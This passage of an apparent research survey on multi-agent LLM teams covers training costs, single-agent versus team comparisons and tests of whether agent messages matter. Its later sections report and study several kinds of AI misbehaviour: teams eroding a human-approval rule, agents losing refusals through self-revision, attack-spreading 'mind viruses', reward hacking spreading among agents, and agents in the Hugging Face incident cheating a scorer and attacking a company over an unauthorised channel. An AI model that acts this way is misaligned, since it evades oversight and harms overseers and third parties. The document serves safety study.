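A fixed role adds almost no overhead, but it becomes a problem if the agent with that role is slow or missing, and any new agent has to know the convention. Zhang describes a different problem that can arise with learned roles, where orchestrators send nearly all their work to one subagent because it is slightly better than the rest. In a trace, the same name appears in almost every assignment. Zhang found no general remedy.

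### Learning the training tasks instead of learning to adapt

A team can also practise on too few tasks, as the language learners with only five populations did. The score on training tasks then keeps rising while the score on held-out tasks levels off or falls. A team that has memorised its training tasks will also do about as well on its first attempt at one of them as on its fifth, and on a new task it will start badly and hardly improve.

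*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) compared training with varied partners to training on varied tasks. In the paper's simplest game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must move to different goals. Agents trained by self-play settled on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and did badly with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with varied partners did better in the original layout but failed when the researchers moved the goals or the starting positions.

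Jha and colleagues then trained agents only by self-play but placed the goals and agents at random in each game. These agents did better with strangers than either of the other groups, even in the original layout, which the researchers had kept out of their training. They scored 0.931 out of a maximum of 1. A player that always responded perfectly would score 0.955, because it would lose 1 point on each of three steps to its goal and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for 191 of a possible 200 points.

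This fits the finding in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures between strangers. An agent that has seen thousands of layouts can't rely on "red goes up", so it has to watch where its partner is going. More layouts would not solve the lever game, where agents have nothing to watch before choosing. For a repair team, collecting many different repositories takes more effort than copying one, but it may avoid the need to train a population of partners.

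### What training runs cost

Most of these remedies require more runs, and each run of a large team is expensive. Zhang estimates the cost of one run as

$$C \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(L_i\,c_{\text{tok}} + T_i\,c_{\text{tool}}\big) + C_{\text{orch}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of subagents, $L_i$ is the number of tokens that subagent $i$ reads and writes, $T_i$ is the number of tool calls it makes, and $C_{\text{orch}}$ is the cost of the orchestrator's work. Zhang measures tokens by cost and tool calls by delay, so a developer has to convert cost and delay into the same unit before adding them.

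Suppose ten subagents each use 30,000 tokens at \$2 per million and make 20 tool calls that each cost \$0.001 in computer time. Each subagent costs \$0.06 for tokens and \$0.02 for tool calls, so all ten cost \$0.80. If the orchestrator costs another \$0.20, the run costs \$1. A training method that compares eight attempts at each task then costs \$8 per task, or \$8,000 for one pass through 1,000 tasks. If it scores eight attempts before an adaptation step and eight after, the pass costs \$16,000.

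At the 4,000 steps reported for Kimi K2.6, a group of eight runs on one task would take 32,000 steps. Zhang warns against also multiplying by the 300 subagents, because the 4,000 steps already cover the whole team.

Testing for conventions requires more compute because cross-play needs several complete training runs. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 sets of agents for up to nine hours each on one graphics processor, or up to 1,584 hours in total. Fewer runs could have misled them, since three of the eight runs for one version of the program were much weaker than the rest.

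Developers can run teams continuously on some machines while other machines update the weights, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the slowest subagent. Zhang lists this among the common engineering solutions. But by the time a long run finishes, every agent in it may have been updated several times. The faster the weights change, the more the trainer is learning from outdated teammate behavior.

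## Testing whether learned coordination is worth its cost

A team usually costs more to run than a single agent, even after training ends, because its members read and write more tokens on every task. To find out whether the team is worth the extra cost, a developer has to compare it with cheaper ways of doing the same work, such as giving one agent more time or writing better instructions by hand.

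### The comparisons to run

These tests start with the simplest alternative, and every system in them should use the same language model and tools.

1. Run a single agent with the same token budget as the team. Let it use the extra tokens, for example by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.
2. Run a fixed team with hand-written roles. Its lead over the single agent shows what several agents add, and the learned team's lead over it shows what the learning adds. For Meta-Team, learning added 6.6 points on average.
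3. Freeze the learned team's weights, notes and rules before the test. Otherwise the team that does the last task is not the team that did the first.
4. Use held-out tasks, including some that differ from the practice tasks.
5. Repeat the runs. For the learned team, this means repeating the training or revision as well as the test.
6. Report cost beside score, in tokens, money and time, and list the cost of training separately.

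Repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks in a test. On 50 tasks with a success rate of 50%, the score from one run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. More runs reduce the error from random variation between attempts at the same task, but the error from the choice of tasks shrinks only when tasks are added.

Token counts should cover the whole team. In app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests judging an extra agent by how much adding it changes performance relative to the resources it uses.

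The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose training costs \$8,000 and raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, each fixed bug is worth \$50, and the team costs \$1 more per bug than the alternative. The team then gains $0.05 \times 50 - 1 = 1.50$ dollars per bug, so it needs about 5,300 bugs to repay its training. If the team cost \$2.50 more per bug than the alternative, it would never repay its training.

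### A gain that disappears

Suppose a single agent fixes 50 of 100 bugs using 20,000 tokens per bug, and a team fixes 65 using 60,000 tokens per bug. The team appears to be 15 percentage points better, but it used three times as many tokens.

Now let the single agent make up to three attempts at each bug. Suppose it always fixes 30 of the bugs, never fixes another 30, and has an even chance with each attempt at the remaining 40. If the tests reliably show when a repair works, it fixes

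$$30 + 40\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^3}\right) = 65$$

bugs, the same as the team. It also costs less, because it stops as soon as a repair passes. It needs an average of 1, 1.75 and 3 attempts for the three groups, which makes 190 attempts in all, or 38,000 tokens per bug.

This works because the agent can tell which attempt succeeded. If it wrote three market reports instead, it would need some way to choose the best one, and a poor choice could waste the extra tokens.

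### Equal budgets for thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports this kind of comparison on questions that require linking several facts. A single agent and five kinds of hand-designed team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers handle them in order with equal shares of the tokens, and another agent combines the results. The other designs include debates and workers with different roles. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

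| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say this is too few for either arrangement to reason usefully. The single agent did better with 1,000 tokens, and the best team did almost as well as the single agent with 10,000.

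Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team writes from $C$. The data processing inequality says that

$$I(Y;M) \leq I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that sees $C$ could also write the messages itself and then answer as the team would, so the best possible single agent does at least as well.

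A real agent may fall short of this ideal because it overlooks things in a long or confusing text. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30% were replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't reverse the order. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain only what was already in $C$. A subagent that searches the web can add new information, but the experiments didn't test this because the agents had no tools.

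With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the team reached the correct answer in its reasoning but lost it before the final answer. The single agent lost a correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72.

The limit on thinking tokens did not ensure that the teams and the single agent used equal computation. It excluded prompts, which every team member has to read, and agents could use fewer tokens than it allowed. In the Gemini test, the sequential team generated about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent. Both differences favoured the teams, so they strengthen the case for the single agent here.

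### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark on jobs that require tools and repeated contact with the outside world. It compared a single agent with four fixed team designs: an orchestrator with subagents, a debate between equals, a hybrid of the two, and independent agents whose answers are simply joined. The table gives average success rates over eight or nine models. The last column shows the change relative to the single agent for the best and worst team designs.

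| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | +81% to +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, debate | +9% to −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4%, debate | +6% to −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +2% to −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2% to −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39% to −70% |

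The average change over all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but this average is a poor guide to any one task. In the financial work, separate agents could study company filings, regulatory news and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects in a fixed order of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third did only the crafting.

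Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They fitted a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from its average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to about 45%. But the 0.040 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could lie some way from 45%. Office work is already an exception, since debate raised a success rate of 63%.

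The evidence for this saturation is weaker than the paper suggests by calling it the most robust finding. When the analysis allows for having only six benchmarks, the main term that remains significant is the single agent's own score, which shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams. The term that measures fading gains (−0.236) is no longer significant. A related term still is, which suggests that error-prone designs do worse where a single agent is already good. The software and command-line tests also had only 20 tasks each, so a single score on either could be off by about 20 points.

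Token use is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that all systems had equal budgets for reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. However, by its efficiency figures, the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the orchestrator design, although their overall success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%). This is possible only if the orchestrator's team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the gain on financial tasks may partly reflect the extra tokens, and the losses in Minecraft look even worse.

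The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work caused by failed coordination. The independent teams failed tasks about 1.2 times as often as the single agent.

### Many agents at once, but little time saved

A team can also be worth its cost because it finishes sooner. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each, including downloading batches of files, finding the cause of software failures and writing long surveys. The orchestrators chose subagents from the same six smaller models and couldn't use tools or solve the tasks themselves. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5, and the weakest orchestrator scored 25.2. Since all of them had the same subagent models available, the differences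 in score come mainly from the orchestrators.

SwarmBench measures parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only periods when at least one is running. The parallelism gain compares the total time of all model and tool calls with the time that passed on the clock:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}.$$

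Suppose an orchestrator plans for 10 minutes, four subagents then work in parallel for 5 minutes each, and the orchestrator spends 10 minutes combining their results. The rate is 4, but the gain is $(10 + 20 + 10)/25 = 1.6$, because 20 of the 25 minutes go to work that only the orchestrator can do. Rate and gain also differed in the tests, where Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number.

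Even the gain can exaggerate the time saved. If all four subagents ran the same search, the gain would still be 1.6, although a single agent that searched once would also finish in 25 minutes. A developer should therefore compare the team's time to a correct result with a single agent's.

Gao, Jin and colleagues gave a single agent the same dollar budget as the team on four of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the single agent and the team's orchestrator, and the single agent could keep revising its answer until it had spent as much as the team. On long surveys, the single agent scored 26.2 with its usual budget and 31.3 with the team's budget, while the team scored 40.5. Extra spending accounts for about a third of the team's lead. The team also won on questions about many documents and on wide web searches, but not on finding the causes of failures. The team had an advantage besides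 coordination, because the orchestrator could give work to five other models.

### Learned teams or a single strong agent

One argument for learning coordination is that no fixed design works everywhere. The orchestrator design that gained 81% on financial research lost 50% on Minecraft planning. A designer can't choose the right team without knowing the task, but a trained orchestrator can form a team for each task. If it is also allowed to do the work itself, it can learn to skip the team when a single agent would do better. The experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela used only hand-designed teams, so they don't show that trained teams would fail on the same tasks.

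By contrast, a single agent keeps all its evidence in one place, so none is lost in a handover. It needs no training in coordination, and its operator has only one record to read. It also benefits directly when a new model reasons better or makes better use of long documents, which removes some of the reasons for having a team. When Tran and Kiela compared successive Gemini models without a limit on thinking, the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequential team as both improved.

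Much of this dispute depends on whether learned habits carry over to new work. Gao, Jin and colleagues collected lessons from GPT-5.4's runs and gave them to other orchestrators. With Claude Haiku 4.5, lessons from web searches raised the score on web searches from 19.1 to 23.6, but lessons from questions about many documents lowered it to 11.4. On long surveys, lessons from all three other kinds of task helped. Learned coordination can therefore fail on new tasks, just as fixed designs do. The lessons came from runs on SwarmBench, so the gains on the same kind of task may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

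A simple rule may also do much of what an orchestrator would have to learn. Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical model picked the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the model, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had never seen.

A single agent is the better default when all the material fits in its context, when each step depends on the last, or when it already does the job well. The case for several agents is stronger when the parts are independent, when the material is too long or corrupted for one agent to use well, or when finishing early is worth paying for. Learning how to coordinate them makes most sense when an operator has many similar jobs and a fixed team has already either beaten a single agent on the same budget or failed for reasons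 visible in its traces.

### Checking whether the messages matter

A team may win even though its agents ignore one another's messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that even an informative message doesn't prove that agents are communicating, because the receiver may ignore it.

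Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games whose payoffs changed every round. Each agent saw the possible payoffs, exchanged messages with its partner and then chose an action. The messages seemed meaningful because they helped predict the sender's next action. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. In the smallest games, the statistical link between a sender's original message and its action was 0.198 when messages were replaced and 0.202 when they were not, so the usefulness of the messages could not explain the link.

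The agents' messages reflected their planned actions by accident, because the same internal layers of the network produced both. When the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions, the link between them fell to 0.028. Changing a message had almost no effect on the listener in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

To measure listening directly, a developer can hold a situation fixed, change only the message and calculate the mutual information between message and response, as in the test for free-riding. For message $m$ and action $a$, this causal influence is

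$$I(M;A) = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid m)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose a validator is equally likely to report a pass or a failure. If the editor changes the code 90% of the time after a failure and 10% of the time after a pass, the influence is 0.53 bits. The developer has to calculate the influence separately for each situation and then average the results. In the payoff games, the right reply to the same message varies from round to round, so pooling the rounds first could make a listener that uses the messages appear to ignore them.

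Blocking messages is a simpler test, but its results can mislead. A neural network may fail when its message input suddenly contains only zeros, even if the messages never held anything useful. A developer can avoid this by swapping in real messages from other tasks. But a report about the wrong bug may mislead the editor, so a lower score after the swap shows that the reports affect the editor without showing that the original ones helped. To test that, the developer can train or revise another team without that channel, give it the same budget and compare the results.

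The formal definition of listening is also easy to meet, because one possible message that changes the agent's behaviour is enough. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand. *Emergent Language* (2024) defines listening differently and also counts an agent that processes a message and then rejects it. An editor that reads a bad suggestion and rightly ignores it would count as listening under this second definition but score zero on causal influence. The developer should therefore include messages that ought to change the next step, such as a report of a failed test just before the editor submits its repair.

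## How self-revising teams depart from their designers' intentions

A team can beat a single agent on held-out tasks even after dropping a habit that its designers wanted it to keep, and tests of accuracy and cost would not reveal the loss. Suppose the designers of a repair team write a shared rule that agents must ask a person before changing a program's login code. Waiting for an answer takes time, and the score counts only bugs fixed within an hour. After a few late repairs, the team reviews the rule and narrows it to "large changes", then narrows it again in a later review. People now see few of the changes they wanted to check, even though nobody attacked the team and no agent set out to escape supervision.

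### The argument in five steps

The general worry about self-revision rests on five claims:

1. Revision keeps changes that raise the score.
2. Nothing protects a restriction that the score leaves out.
3. Small changes accumulate.
4. What one agent learns spreads to others.
5. Testing each agent alone misses what the team does together.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, express the first two steps with two quantities. For a proposed change $\delta$, $\hat u(\delta)$ is its estimated usefulness, and $c(\delta)$ stands for the evidence of safety and permission that the system requires before saving it. In simplified form, the system saves

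$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta\,:\,c(\delta)=1} \hat u(\delta).$$

Suppose one edit raises the repair rate by 2 points but removes the question about login code, while another raises it by 1 point and keeps the question. The team saves the second edit if $c$ checks for the question, but saves the first if the requirement exists only in the designers' minds. In their survey, Chen and colleagues stress that success in one setting is evidence of usefulness, not permission for wider use. They present this difference as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

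The first step describes some systems better than others. The hyperagents' archive favours versions with high scores. Meta-Team's checks, however, catch only broken edits, so an edit that dropped the login question could pass without raising the score. A team can therefore lose a restriction through a careless edit as well as through selection.

### What agents learn from harmless work

If the second step is right, agents should become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks, because those tasks give them practice at acting but not at refusing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven language models with fixed weights. Agents working alone did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored short lessons from them. For each new task, an agent retrieved the three most relevant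 lessons. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks on which the agent behaved unsafely.

With a memory fixed before the test, the rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The results were similar when agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. To check that longer instructions alone were not the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length:

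| Model | Before learning | With its own lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore accounts for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The lesson was usually a general recipe for completing tasks, or a step that is harmless in most settings but risky in that one, such as lighting a flame. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson had only helped the agent format its answer correctly. In those cases, the agent may have been just as ready to do harm before the lesson but unable to produce a correctly formatted answer.

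A further experiment restored the missing restriction. GPT-4o agents also met harmful tasks while they were learning, and the researchers controlled what the agents remembered about these tasks. Memories of carrying them out made the agents less safe. Memories of refusing them kept the attack success rate down, even when mixed with memories of carrying them out. This supports the second step, since safety held up better when the agents also learned from refusals. But agents with memories of refusing also completed fewer harmless tasks, so a designer can't protect a restriction simply by storing as many refusals as possible.

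### An agent that trained itself

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and undesirable results. One of its cases is SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing. A tutor program set the agent increasingly difficult tasks based on what it could already do, and training then changed its weights. On 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-use agents, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after.

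Before training, the agent refused a request to insert a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. After training, it began making the edit. It also no longer avoided clicking on fraudulent websites, as it had before. Another language model judged that the agent's intentions had become less safe in most categories, which suggests that greater competence alone did not explain the increase in completed unsafe actions.

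The change was uneven. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on fraudulent websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. The groups were small, and the researchers apparently did not score the same number of cases each time, since 18.2% is 2 in 11 and 71.4% is 5 in 7. If all 140 cases had counted in both tests, the overall rise would be about 2.7 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

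Written notes had a larger effect in another of Shao and colleagues' tests. SE-Agent, a separate system despite its name, worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Its model refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them in its context. Successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests the model no longer refused still didn't result in a successful attack. Telling the model to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

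### Gradual and sudden change

Small losses are easy to miss. Suppose a team refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each revision removes 2% of the refusals that remain. After one revision it refuses 97%. In a comparison on 100 requests per version, that drop is only about one standard error, so it would not stand out. After 50 revisions the team refuses

$$0.99 \times 0.98^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

An operator who compares each version only with the one before might never notice the loss, but a comparison with the original would show it clearly.

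Shao and colleagues studied language models that trained themselves on coding problems the models had created. They measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline. In Zhao and colleagues' agents, which learned through memory, the attack success rate instead rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

A single event can also cause the damage. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent stored its experiences over 100 rounds using the memory system of AgentNet, the team without a chairman. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The third step is therefore incomplete,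 because one well-rewarded mistake can change a team's behavior.

A change can outlast the event that produced it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for self-revising agents. All 40 left a lasting change, and the framework's security scanner stopped only one on the route that the agent uses to revise itself. The test shows that little may stop a bad change once it reaches that route, but not how often ordinary revision goes wrong, because an attacker supplied the harmful material.

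Lin and colleagues also point out that when agents can edit their own structure, they can alter permission checks and other safety mechanisms like any other part of the program. Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this risk with hyperagents by keeping the evaluator and the tasks out of the program's reach.

### When experience does little harm

Not every agent becomes less safe as it gains experience. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran a test by Shao and colleagues, this time on 11 newer models. The test gives a model a stored history in which a shortcut earned good ratings, and then a new request for which the shortcut is wrong. In one of the original cases, a medical assistant had learned that reassurance was rated well, and it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

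In the ten customer-service cases, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers at least 90% of the time after reading such a history. Without it, the rate was zero for all but one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested. A warning in the instructions cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100%. The researchers designed these histories, so the results show how models react to a misleading record but give little evidence of how often a working team would produce one.

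In a second experiment in the same report, agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw spent 48 hours reading and posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could alter their own memory and core instructions. The agents ran on four models, with starting instructions that ranged from trusting everyone to verifying everything. Liu and colleagues designed 30 attacks to compare the agents' original and altered memories. Each attack hid instructions in a web page. Twelve used pages that looked like part of the agents' own platform, and 18 used imitations of outside sites such as banks.

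Liu and colleagues conclude that this interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". The conclusion is cautious and covers only two days, but it counts against the idea that self-revision among other agents always reduces safety.

Agents can also add restrictions. In *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 simulated agents lived on a grid where access to water affected their survival. Each could rewrite a profile of its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries. In the pilot data the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. The paper warns that what an agent writes about itself in its profile need not match what it does.

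### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

The fourth step concerns a team whose members read one another's messages and notes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent instructions containing an idea and a drive to spread it, which at first the agent could do only through direct messages. They had used another language model to write many versions of these instructions and kept those that spread best.

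Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. At the end of each run, a language model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 based on how strongly the file promoted the idea, and only agents that scored 3 counted as infected.

Benign ideas generally spread among agents running on every model tested. In one run, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted from their coding task into a project to protect whale sounds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions almost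 completely prevented the spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". A rough calculation shows why it might not stay limited in larger teams. If an infected agent contacts $k$ others and each adopts the idea with probability $a$, it infects on average

$$R = k\,a$$

others. With five contacts and a 10% chance, $R$ is 0.5, and the idea reaches about two agents in all, including the first, before it dies out. With 20 contacts and the same 10% chance, $R$ is 2, and the idea can spread through most of a large network. A test of one agent would give 10% in both cases.

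Cheating can appear throughout a network of agents without spreading from one to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers ran an experiment with 9,167 agents, planting one cheating agent in networks of 256. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. They might have done so because the team was large or because honest teammates kept failing, so a separate experiment varied both conditions. Without such a comparison, an investigator could wrongly conclude that cheating had spread between agents when many had started independently.

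*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* also includes a test that bears more closely on self-revision. One agent sees either an accepted cheat or an empty record while it solves a problem, and then writes notes. A fresh agent tackles a second problem with only those notes. If it cheats more often when the first agent saw the cheat, the notes must have passed on the habit. Comparing agents within one long conversation can't establish this, because the agent can still see everything it said and did on the first problem when it starts the second.

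In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported a study of 100 research agents in which cheating spread through shared channels and other agents organised against it. The shared channels therefore did not push the whole group in one direction, and counting only the cheaters would have missed the resistance.

### Safe parts in an unsafe arrangement

A team can behave differently from its parts even if no idea spreads. Shao and colleagues tested this with AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to combine calls to a language model. AFlow started with a single call that wrote an answer, and revised this arrangement for 20 rounds on programming exercises. The researchers then asked the best-scoring version for malicious code. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

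The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers independently and then combined them in a further step. This gives the model three chances to find a good solution to a programming exercise, but when a request was harmful, the last step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

If each of three independent attempts refuses with probability $r$, and the last step picks any proper answer over a refusal, the arrangement refuses only when all three attempts do, with probability $r^3$. A model that refuses 90% of requests would refuse only 73% in this arrangement. For the experiment's 36.3% refusal rate, the formula gives 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. The match is only suggestive, because the model's three attempts at the same request probably agree more often than independent attempts would, so other changes in the arrangement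 may have contributed. When Shao and colleagues told the combining step to pay attention to safety, the refusal rate rose only to 13.1%.

This result supports the first, second and fifth steps. AFlow kept the arrangement that scored best on programming, that score did not include refusals, and testing a single call to the model would have missed most of the damage.

Tools that agents build can cause a similar problem. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents built a tool for the first task and could reuse it for the second, which involved a security risk. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the tool itself was unsafe in 28% of cases, and in another 40% the agent used a sound tool unsafely.

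In one example from the same research, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could still identify patients. In a team with a shared library, a second agent might pick up the tool without knowing which records it was built for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised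 message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked. This resembles the start of the argument about revision, in which agents do what raises their score and neglect whatever else their designers wanted.

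The incident supports the fourth and fifth steps more directly. Ideas and files passed between hundreds of agents, and a test of one isolated agent could not have shown what they would do together. But these accounts would hold even if the agents had not saved improved rules for later tasks, and Chen and colleagues cite the incident as one that matters even though self-revision did not cause the failure.

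Earlier training may have contributed to the agents' misconduct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to check whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs that rewarded it. If it can, the agents learned the tendency to cheat in training, even though they improvised their cooperation. Outsiders can't determine this from the messages alone. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access, although METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

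### Trained, written or improvised

An agent that improvises a bad plan during one run gives different evidence from a team that saves a bad rule and follows it on the next hundred tasks. The cases fall into several groups:

| Case | How the behaviour arose | Evidence about self-revision |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Training changed one agent's weights | Direct, but no team |
| Zhao and colleagues' agents, and SE-Agent | The agents wrote notes from their own experience | Direct, but no team |
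| Misleading histories in sales, service, medicine and finance | Researchers designed the memories | Shows what such memories can do |
| AFlow | An automated search wrote the arrangement and kept the best scorer | Direct, and about coordination |
| Mind viruses | Researchers planted the idea, and agents improvised its spread | Shows how an idea could travel through saved notes |
| DeepMind's research agents | Cheating spread between agents during the study | Indirect |
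| Hugging Face incident | Agents improvised the cooperation, perhaps after training that encouraged cheating | Indirect |

Only AFlow revised the coordination itself, and it combined repeated calls to one model rather than a team of agents with separate roles and memories. The evidence is fairly strong that single agents can lose safe habits through self-revision and that agents can influence one another. The full argument combines these two findings, but none of these experiments followed a self-revising team through all five steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test multi-agent settings.

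The experiments mostly measure what happens when agents acquire new habits by a fixed method, which is not meta-learning in the strict sense. A team that also revised how it learns might lose restrictions faster or get better at keeping them, depending on how it judged its revisions.

### Reading what the team has written

One reply to the argument is that a team that revises its notes is safer than one that retrains itself, because its changes are readable. An operator who sees "ask about login code" become "ask about large changes to login code" can change it back. SEAgent's drift, by contrast, was in its weights, where nobody could have read it.

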